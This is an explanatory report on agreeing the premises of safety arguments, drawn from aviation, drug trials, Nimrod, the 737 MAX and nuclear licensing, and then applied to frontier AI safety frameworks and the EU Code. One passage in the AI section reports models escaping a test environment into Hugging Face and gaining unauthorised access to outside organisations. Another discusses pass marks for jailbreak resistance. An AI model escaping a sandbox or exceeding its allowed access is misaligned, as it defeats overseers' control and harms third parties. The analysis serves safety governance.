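The parties also have to agree in advance when the trial ends. Suppose the contractor plans to stop at 3.0 million kilometres if nobody is hurt, but to continue to 4.7 million if there is one injury. Each distance would be correct if it were the only planned stopping point. But this plan gives the contractor two chances to pass, so a shuttle whose injury rate is exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise that percentage again.

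The contractor has its own reason to study the criterion before signing it, because a shuttle that is safer than required can still fail the trial by chance. A shuttle that is twice as safe as the limit requires has only a 22% chance of completing 3.0 million kilometres without a serious injury, and one that is ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. If the parties choose the longer trial and allow one injury, the shuttle that is ten times as safe passes 92% of the time.

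A single shuttle would need 41 years to cover three million kilometres. A fleet of about forty could do it in a year, but under the record, results from other sites count only for mechanical parts. The contractor therefore cannot meet this criterion by driving on the campus loop.

### What testing cannot show

The shuttle's limit is less strict than aviation's. To show with 95% confidence that there is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without one. A single aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to log them.

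Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that this problem remains even if one uses prior beliefs about the system instead of confidence levels. Someone who starts with no particular view of the failure rate and sees a system run for *t* hours without failing should put the chance of a further *x* hours without failure at about t / (t + x). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is about one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. Concluding much more than this requires strong reasons to trust the system before the test, and most of the support for the claim then comes from those reasons, not the test.

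Software makes the problem worse because the hours count only if the test conditions resemble real use, and a new version may contain a new fault. Under entry 1 of the shuttle's record, any change of software reopens the review. If the contractor updates the software every month, it will never accumulate enough driving unless the two sides agree when driving on earlier versions still counts.

When testing cannot establish the rate, the parties have to agree on other evidence and on why it is good enough. For example, the FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, however unlikely the failure appears. For complex systems that engineers cannot test exhaustively, it accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements and design, which must be more rigorous where a malfunction could do more harm. For emergency exits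 and other evacuation equipment, the FAA abandoned probabilities because too many things can lead to an evacuation, and it instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

A manufacturer can also divide a very small probability into larger ones that are easier to test. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. About 300,000 hours of testing without a failure would support each figure. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one in a hundred failures of the first channel also disables the second, perhaps because both run the same faulty software, the rate of double failures is one in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the limit.

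To stay within the limit, no more than one in 10,000 failures may affect both channels. Showing this by testing would require observing about 30,000 failures of the first channel without losing the second, which would take three billion hours. Independence therefore has to come from the design, for example from separate power supplies, and the reviewer has to rely on an argument for it rather than test results. The FAA expects applicants to look specifically for causes that could make several systems fail at once.

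The two sides could begin with the parts of the shuttle they can test. To show with 95% confidence that the brakes fail in fewer than one stop in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 stops without a failure, which a test rig stopping once a minute could complete in three weeks. They would then need to agree how the brakes, the pedestrian detector and the remote stop combine, and which faults could affect all of them. The transport office could also issue a provisional permit at first, for one shuttle at 10 kilometres per hour, and suspend it after an agreed number of near misses. The shuttle would still not have met the limit of one serious injury per million kilometres, but fewer people would be at risk while the parties learned more.

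### Agreeing on the evidence before a drug trial

Drug companies can settle the evidence standard with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before an expensive study begins. Through a special protocol assessment, a company can ask the FDA to review the detailed plan, or protocol, for certain important studies, commonly a late-stage trial meant to provide the main evidence that a drug works. The company submits the protocol with specific questions, and the FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If they agree, they record in writing details such as the trial's design, size, main outcome and statistical analysis.

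Congress gave these agreements legal force in 1997. The company must follow the agreed protocol, and once the trial has begun, FDA can change the agreement only if the company consents in writing or the head of the reviewing division finds that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness, has emerged since the trial started. A reviewer can't change the agreement just because they now prefer another design.

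The agreement covers how the drug will be tested, but FDA does not promise to approve it, since the results may be disappointing or the drug may have serious side effects.

FDA used its power to withdraw in 2013. It had agreed with the company Amarin on a trial called ANCHOR, which tested whether the fish-oil drug Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in patients already taking statins. The drug did lower them, but large trials of other drugs had meanwhile cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevents heart attacks. FDA rescinded the agreement because a drop in triglycerides, which the trial had measured in place of heart attacks, no longer looked like a reliable sign of benefit.

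A later Amarin trial with more than 8,000 patients counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events directly and found about 25% fewer with Vascepa. In 2019 FDA approved the drug for reducing that risk. This does not show that withdrawing the agreement was wrong, because the doubt was about the triglyceride measure and not only about this drug. But a company that agrees on a substitute measure risks losing the agreement if the measure comes into doubt, even if its drug works.

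The shuttle's near misses are a substitute measure as well. If the two sides agree to count them because serious injuries are too rare, they should write down the premise that fewer near misses mean fewer injuries and agree on what evidence against it would end the arrangement. The FDA rule is stricter than the shuttle's revised entry 13, which lets new evidence reopen an entry even if the issue is not essential. The stricter rule is fairer for a criterion that a contractor will spend years trying to meet, provided the transport office can still suspend the service at once.

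### Do numerical limits give false precision?

Critics object that numerical limits look far more exact than the knowledge behind them. Aviation's limit of one in a billion depends on a rough accident rate, a guess that a tenth of accidents came from system failures, and a convenient assumption that there are about a hundred failure conditions. If the British authority had assumed a thousand conditions, the limit would be ten times stricter. An engineer may declare that a design complies because its calculated failure probability is 0.8 in a billion, even though the component failure rates used in the calculation could be wrong by a factor of ten.

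The objection is right about the engineer's calculation but not about the limit. A limit records a decision about where to draw a line, and a round number is adequate for that. Nobody calls a speed limit of 30 miles per hour falsely precise because 29 would have done as well. False precision appears when someone compares an uncertain estimate with the limit as though the estimate were exact. Stating the required confidence corrects this, which is one reason a criterion needs to include it.

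FAA largely accepts this in its guidance. It treats its figures as aids to judgement, and can still reject a design that meets the figure if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also says that the figures are not targets for accident rates. FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them, together with its other requirements, have had an acceptable safety record in service, which is a better reason for using the values than the guesses that produced them.

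Without a numerical limit, an inspector would still have to judge how much risk is "reasonable", but the operator would learn the inspector's limit only after the decision.

A harder problem is that people start to treat the number as a target. ONR meant its lower values to guide inspectors, and they have no legal force, yet it now has to stress that they are not targets for operators. A contractor can also adjust one assumption after another until the calculated risk falls just below the limit. Requiring 95% confidence does not prevent this, because the confidence level covers chance variation in the data, not mistakes in the assumptions. The assessor should therefore ask the contractor to report how wrong each important assumption would have to be for the shuttle to fail the criterion. If the shuttle passes only when the staff member reacts within 2.1 seconds, checking the timed drills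 matters more than calculating the injury rate more precisely.

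## What goes wrong when starting points are left implicit?

The shuttle's assessor can question the two-second reaction time because it is in the record. Some premises are never recorded, and those that are can still be wrong. Starting points fail in four main ways.

| Failure | Example on the campus loop | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody states the premise | Both sides take it for granted that the remote stop has a radio signal along the whole loop | Asking what each safety measure needs in order to work |
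| Both sides accept the premise, but nobody tests it | The record gives a reaction time of two seconds, and nobody holds a drill | An agreed test, with a date |
| The premise was sound until the system changed | The contractor measures braking distances, then adds four seats | A list of the premises that depend on each part |
| The two sides read a term differently | "Daylight" means sunrise to sunset to the contractor, and enough light for the cameras to the assessor | A written definition |

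### The Nimrod: a premise nobody wrote down

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air.

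The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who assumed this treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the fire hazard from the hot pipe. The project team later rated that hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

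*MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases for aircraft, describes some of the errors that got through.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some parts |
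| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected most of this quickly. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that nobody at the fleet's home base helped draw up the safety case, and very few there knew it existed.

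The premise that the Nimrod was safe anyway would have been easy to challenge if somebody had written it down. The fleet had already lost at least three aircraft, one of them after a fire that could not be put out. The 30 years of flying were also weak evidence, because the Nimrod entered service in 1969 and received its permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The first twenty years therefore gave no evidence about the danger of that equipment, just as the contractor's summer driving is poor evidence about term time.

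Assuming that the aircraft was "safe anyway" also made the argument circular, because the safety case was supposed to show that it was safe. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The military manual still calls them safety cases. The new name would probably have achieved little by itself, since people can assume a risk is under control as easily as they can assume an aircraft is safe.

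Agreeing a list of premises at the start could have helped prevent the loss of Nimrod XV230 only if someone had checked the list against the aircraft. Writing down the premise would have given a sceptic something to challenge, but the Nimrod had no effective sceptic. QinetiQ was supposed to be the sceptic but never clarified its role. The review concludes that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

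### Four assumptions about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX succeeded the 737 Next Generation (NG) and has larger engines. In some conditions the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still indicated a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

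On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. On both flights, a false reading from one angle sensor activated MCAS.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part in both investigations, examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions about pilots, in substance:

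1. Pilots readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual direction, without a special procedure.
2. Countering the movement takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots immediately relieve any extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming, which means adjusting the stabiliser.
4. Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

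Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, and they were consistent with two FAA rules and the FAA's flight test guide. One of the rules requires a design that lets pilots initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing assumed this in its assessment, although it is something a manufacturer has to achieve. The third assumption comes almost word for word from the guide: "It is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action". The guide uses it to explain why strong forces on the controls do not last long.

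On this basis, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", even if the stabiliser moved as far as MCAS could take it. The FAA's current scale allows a major failure to be about 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one. A catastrophic rating would also have triggered the FAA's rule against single failures, so MCAS, which one faulty sensor could activate, would have had little chance of approval.

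Boeing checked the rating with pilots in a simulator. It made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose going down. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause this movement, so the tests left out the stall warning that a false angle reading also sets off, which shakes the control column, and the alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The tests showed that pilots could deal with a runaway stabiliser when little else was wrong, but not that they would recognise one among several other alarms.

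The crews of both accident flights had to deal with the alarms and the automatic stabiliser movement at the same time. On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain partly corrected it about three seconds after it ended. On the Lion Air flight, the stabiliser moved by itself more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly countered the last few. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different Lion Air crew had met the same fault, switched off the electric trim after several automatic movements, and landed safely. The NTSB found that the crews' responses differed across all three flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions.

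### Where the four seconds came from

Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines how the FAA certified the aircraft. The FAA invited specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to carry out the review with its own staff. Their findings include a history of one number.

FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before they correct a fault, often one second for recognising it and three for reacting. The delay allows for the time that pilots need in service. Manufacturers, the team observed, seem to use the guidance the other way round, as grounds for assuming that pilots will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

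0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing assumed that pilots could easily overcome a movement of a little over one degree. The Ethiopian captain's first correction came about twelve seconds after the movement began.

The team found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The three-second figure dates back decades, to when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and the team cites a 1968 circular. In a NASA experiment, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. FAA studies of general aviation pilots, who mostly fly small aircraft, recorded delays of many seconds and sometimes many minutes. Even so, a manufacturer had to justify its recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

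These assumptions were explicit, unlike the Nimrod's. Anyone could read the FAA's guidance, Boeing applied it, and the FAA approved the resulting assessment. Agreement did not make the assumptions true, and it may have done some harm, because neither side has much reason to test a premise the other accepts.

An agreed way of testing the premises, which is task 7b on Krabbe's list, might have prevented the crashes, though a longer list of agreed premises would not have. Boeing and the FAA could have agreed to put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator without telling them what would fail, feed in a false angle reading with all the alarms it would trigger, and time the pilots' response. The NTSB recommended something similar when it asked the FAA to develop robust methods for validating assumptions about pilots and then require manufacturers to use them.

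FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that the crew would respond correctly, partly because they also had to show that their controls and warnings minimised crew errors. A record of starting points should put such a condition next to the assumption, or people will remember only the assumption.

### A change to MCAS in March 2016

Boeing first designed the MAX's version of MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016 it decided to extend the function to low speeds, to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. The NTSB reports that pilots then reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and the ratings stayed the same.

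The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's safety assessment stopped at revision C of the MCAS requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D, and the aircraft entered service with revision E. The team saw no documented safety analysis of either later version. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and saw no need for a new assessment. This is compatible with pilots having confirmed a rating in a simulator, since they can do that without anyone rewriting the analysis. But a reviewer who relied on the assessment would have been reading about an earlier and milder MCAS.

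Boeing also concluded that several unwanted activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would re-trim after each. This conclusion follows if the third assumption about pilots is true. The Lion Air crew re-trimmed repeatedly but eventually could not keep up with the activations.

The angle sensors are a clearer example of a premise that no longer held. The MAX used the same sensors as the NG, which did not have MCAS. A false reading could confuse a crew on the NG, but on the MAX it could activate MCAS, which could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing carried over its assumptions about how crews respond to false readings without formally validating them for the MAX.

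One Boeing analysis of combined failures covered only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore did not notice how much worse a single false reading had become.

Under the rule for reopening premises in the shuttle's record, any new software version reopens the review. A similar rule would have applied to revision D, but it might have missed the sensors, because nobody had changed them. The reviewers recommended that manufacturers examine the parts that affect a change as well as the parts it affects. A record of starting points could list the parts that each premise depends on and the parts that supply data to each new function. A search for "angle sensor" would then have found both MCAS and the old assumptions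 about false readings.

### One phrase, two readings

The phrase "areas affected by the change" comes from the FAA's rule for modified aircraft, which requires the manufacturer to reassess only what it has changed and whatever the change affects. As the reviewers understood the rule, the whole aircraft counts as affected until the manufacturer shows otherwise. Boeing instead presented each change separately, with the areas it thought that change affected. FAA officials disagreed with one another about how to apply the rule, and neither the rule nor the FAA's guidance clearly defines "affect". Under the narrower reading, MCAS did not affect the angle sensors, so they were left out of the assessment.

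The certification basis was also ambiguous. Boeing and the FAA had applied a recent rule on designing flight-deck equipment around the crew only in part, and Boeing never assessed MCAS against it. The certification basis listed exceptions for about 40 other rules but none for this one, so a reader would think that it covered the whole aircraft.

Boeing and the FAA also had smaller misunderstandings. In an issue paper on pilot training, they used the same two abbreviations with different meanings, and the FAA closed the paper without anyone correcting the discrepancy. The reviewers do not connect this mistake with the crashes.

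People can also misread what a number is for. The probability of a particular MCAS failure had to be no more than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in a thousand because the aircraft would rarely be in a certain part of its flight envelope (its range of speeds and manoeuvres), so the system itself had to achieve only one in 10,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure came from the flight-test guide, and the reviewers thought it was meant for selecting test flights, not for this kind of calculation.

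After the Nimrod accident, a coroner recommended grounding the fleet until the RAF had made certain repairs. According to a summary reproduced by Parallel Project Training, Haddon-Cave concluded that the coroner had misunderstood "as low as reasonably practicable". The coroner had taken no part in the safety case, so the parties could not have relied on a shared understanding of the term, and definitions need to be clear to people in that position.

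This is probably the easiest of the four failures to prevent. A glossary would have explained the abbreviations. Defining "affect" would have needed more thought, because a definition that left out the sources of a function's data would have repeated the mistake.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing and the FAA shared the general assumptions about pilots, but the FAA only partly knew how Boeing applied them to MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, while the details, including important assumptions, remained in Boeing's internal documents. The summary also arrived too late to influence the design. Boeing described MCAS across several documents, and the FAA staff who heard about it worked in separate groups. Boeing removed MCAS from the draft pilot manual, and the FAA board that assessed training did not fully know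 about MCAS.

The roles of proponent and reviewer had also blurred. The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and it delegated much of the work on the MAX this way, including the MCAS safety documents. Boeing's unit for these approvals had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The reviewers also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees acting for the FAA.

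The reviewers believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. This is the best evidence in these cases that a more explicit opening stage could have changed the outcome, although the reviewers made this judgement after two crashes, when they already knew where to look.

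A premise can also be wrong when it is recorded in the right place, an issue paper. In the G-1 paper, Boeing argued for keeping some older rules because differences between the MAX and the NG might confuse pilots. Boeing assumed that the MAX would replace the NG and that MAX pilots would be experienced on the NG. However, some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX. Somebody still needed to check the premise against the airlines' plans.

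### Oklo: a failure that cost time

Unsettled starting points can also delay a project without harming anyone. In March 2020 the American company Oklo applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for permission to build and operate a small reactor, the Aurora, in Idaho. The NRC accepted the application that June under a new two-step procedure, described in World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* (2022). The first step gave Oklo a chance to fill gaps that the NRC had already identified.

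Two of the gaps were the maximum credible accident, roughly the worst accident that the designer considers plausible, and the safety classification, which determines how strict the requirements are for each part of the plant. The rest of the review would depend on both. A reviewer can't judge whether a reactor would survive its worst accident until the two sides agree on what that accident is.

Oklo and the NRC did not agree. According to Energy Central (2022), the NRC asked for more information in September 2020, and the two sides went through three rounds of questions on the maximum credible accident by October 2021. In July 2021, sixteen months after applying, Oklo submitted reports that included its methods for analysing the accident and for licensing the plant. It added to them in October. NRC staff concluded that the reports did not close the gaps. NRC's *Combined License Application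 Documents for Aurora* lists the decision on the two methods and the denial of the whole application under the same date, 6 January 2022.

In its letter to Oklo, the NRC (2022) wrote that the company had "repeatedly failed to submit the information needed" to complete the first step. *Citing ‘Significant Information Gaps,’ NRC Cans Oklo Advanced Reactor Project* (Weiss, 2022) reported that Andrea Veil, who directed the NRC's reactor office, spoke of "significant information gaps" about possible accidents and safety equipment. The NRC denied the application almost 22 months after Oklo submitted it, according to the agency's news release (NRC, 2022), but Oklo could apply again.

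Oklo told the magazine POWER that its application was the first the NRC had ever accepted for an advanced plant, so everyone had many new things to learn. The company said it saw the work as a foundation for supplying more information and wanted to continue with the NRC. Both accounts may be right, because a first applicant can easily leave out something the regulator considers essential when neither has an earlier case to refer to.

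Oklo's application did not get through the first step of its review. That step was much like an opening stage, so the application did not fail for lack of one. The problem was that Oklo and the regulator were still discussing methods more than a year after the application. If they had agreed on what an adequate accident analysis contains before Oklo applied in March 2020, Oklo might have submitted one, or learned sooner that its method was inadequate. The first step did at least prevent a full technical review of a design whose worst accident was still in dispute.

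### How common are these failures?

Three cases can't show how often safety arguments rest on bad starting points. HSE has reviewed many real safety cases, and *MASSC Issue 3* relays a list of the problems it found in the poor ones. These include "unjustified and implicit assumptions", assertions in place of reasoned argument, and unidentified major hazards. The list has no counts, so it shows that experienced inspectors recognise the problem but not how common it is.

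Kelly (2011) points out in *Safety Cases* that developers know more about their products than regulators do, and that evidence contains assumptions and implicit judgements that somebody needs to state and defend. An engineer who has worked on a braking system for ten years may no longer notice what she takes for granted about it, while the assessor doesn't know enough to ask.

Like Buhl and colleagues, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve. Wilkinson, reviewing a critical paper by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, objects that it gives far more space to the Nimrod than to researchers who have found benefits. Better evidence would be hard to get because, as Wilkinson also points out, nobody can easily prove that a safety case prevented an accident that did not happen.

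Lessons about starting points are subject to the same bias, because investigators examine the premises behind an aircraft that crashes but not those behind the thousands that land. Some of the aircraft that land probably rely on untested assumptions that happen to be true. A fair study would choose a sample of safety cases before anyone knew how the systems performed, list their unstated or untested premises, and follow the systems for years.

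## Does frontier AI have any agreed starting points?

Frontier AI has many written starting points, but developers wrote most of them, and reviewers have rarely had a chance to reject one. Some are in safety frameworks, policies in which a developer explains how it looks for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. Twelve companies have published a framework, as they promised to do at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Other starting points are in the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and in the laws of California and New York.

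*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The median total was 18%. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, scored highest with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

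The scores measure what companies promise in one document, so a company with careful engineers but a thin policy scores badly. The criteria are deliberately demanding. SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. The findings on particular clauses are more useful than the totals because readers can check them against the quoted text. These findings describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

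### Shared assumptions

Companies largely agree on which dangers to look for. Nine of the twelve monitor two to four kinds of risk, usually from a short list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* has nearly the same list, plus threats to fundamental rights. Under the Code, a company must cover certain risks and add any others it identifies.

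The companies disagree about some of the risks to cover. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and AI systems that copy themselves, because it considers the research on them immature. A reviewer could challenge that reason, but most companies give no reason for what they exclude. Nine of the twelve scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored 10% at most.

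Even where companies agree on a danger, only Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios of how it would lead to harm. xAI, for example, sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. A reviewer can use such a list to ask which step each safeguard blocks. Without it, a reviewer may know what the safeguards are but not how the harm would happen.

The assumptions behind safeguards are even harder to find. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for stating what must be true for their protections against loss of control to work. Google DeepMind, which scored highest, acknowledges that such protections rest on assumptions, such as how inclined a model is to misbehave, but does not list them for each protection.

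The Code comes closer to a proper record. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the remaining risk and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". This resembles a premise recorded with the conditions for reopening it. But the Code has no step at which the AI Office accepts or refuses each premise, so only the signatory has agreed to the report's assumptions, just as only the author has agreed to an assumption oval in a safety case diagram.

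### Operating context

A general-purpose model has no fixed loop like the shuttle's. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Other firms also train a model further and build it into their own products, which makes it hard to say where the developer's system ends.

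Under the Code, the signatory describes how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it. It also has to consider, as far as it can foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available to the model. It is useful that the signatory writes all this before release, but expected use is a forecast, not a limit like the shuttle's route. If customers find a new use for the model, the description is merely out of date, whereas the contractor has broken the terms of its claim if the shuttle leaves the loop.

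It is also unsettled whether the context includes a company's own tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think this puts testing beyond the Act's reach. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

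The AI Office and the companies are in roughly the position the contractor and the city would be in if they asked whether the safety claim covered the depot only after the shuttle had rolled out of it overnight and hit a parked car. Companies that sign the Code recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but this does not settle what the Act itself requires. The Act's requirements before release matter because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, companies often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside can use them.

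### Evidence standard

Signatories of the Code agree to test models with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", including open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. After release, they give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. They may not take action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

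These are procedural starting points, and they go beyond what companies had offered on their own. All twelve frameworks scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators report without interference.

"State of the art" is a weaker starting point, because it sets a standard for the methods but not for how strong the result must be. There is not much agreement on the methods either, as Ziosi and colleagues find little consensus about how outsiders should test a model, how much the tests should cover, or what should follow from the results. In early audits, the developer often chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto publication. The AI Office has held a workshop on who is qualified and independent enough to evaluate models, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

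None of the frameworks set a measurable pass mark for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest what one might look like: fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed, a jailbreak being a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. At first sight this is far easier to show than the shuttle's injury rate. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, then 95% confidence requires

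0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

A tester could make 299 attempts in an afternoon, but the calculation assumes that they are a random sample of what attackers will try. Real attackers abandon methods that fail and share the ones that work. The parties would therefore have to agree on who plays the attacker, for how long and with what help, and those choices would affect the result more than the 1% figure would.

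Some companies fix the timing of their tests in advance. Anthropic's 2025 framework set testing intervals in both time and computing power. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to retest every three months, or whenever performance had increased sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this point.

### Capability thresholds

Most frameworks express risk tolerance through capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises extra safeguards. If testing shows that a model has reached a threshold, the company strengthens its protections against misuse and theft, or holds the model back. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish companies that treat a threshold mainly as a point at which to stop from those that set a series of thresholds, with stricter measures at each one.

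OpenAI has one of the more exact thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. More often, a threshold is a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", with no account of how much help is meaningful. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds.

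Thresholds are popular for a good reason. A company can test what a model is able to do before releasing it, but it has no long record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Ability is only one factor in the risk, though. Suppose that each year 200 groups try to black out a city, that 5% of them get past a model's safeguards, and that 2% of those succeed with the model's help. If nobody succeeds without it, the expected number of blackouts is

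200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year

or one every five years. A capability test bears only on the 2%. If the number of groups doubles, so does the number of blackouts, while the model's test results stay the same. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for tracking such outside factors.

A threshold therefore shows that a harm has become possible, but not how likely it is or, in many cases, how severe it would be. Some companies do specify the severity they have in mind, as does SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

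| Source | People harmed | Or damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI, misuse only | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion |
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

So an attack that killed eighty people could be catastrophic under California law but still fall below both companies' thresholds. The contractor and the assessor also had to agree on a definition of "catastrophic" for the shuttle.

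None of the three definitions includes a maximum probability. Stelling and colleagues found no company that expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, as the aviation and nuclear limits do. Meta scored 22% for setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Almost no company described seeking outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. For misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, the company called its thresholds exploratory and wrote that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria".

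Missing probabilities also make it difficult to add risks together. The frameworks mostly treat each danger separately, so a model could stay just below every threshold and still be too dangerous overall. Ziosi and colleagues find that the rules for judging a model's total risk are often absent or implicit.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Many companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to some baseline. This resembles the French GAMAB principle, but in transport, where that principle applies, the parties can name the existing system, such as the bus that a shuttle replaces. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers use at least four baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and rivals' models.

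The choice can decide the verdict. Suppose a new model gives an untrained attacker a 4% chance of success.

| Baseline | Attacker's chance with the baseline | The new model looks |
|---|---|---|
| The world before such models, with only a search engine | 1% | Four times as dangerous |
| A human expert giving advice | 6% | A third less dangerous |
| The company's previous model | 3% | A third more dangerous |
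| A rival's model | 5% | A fifth less dangerous |

All four comparisons are accurate. A company that chooses among them after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the model passes.

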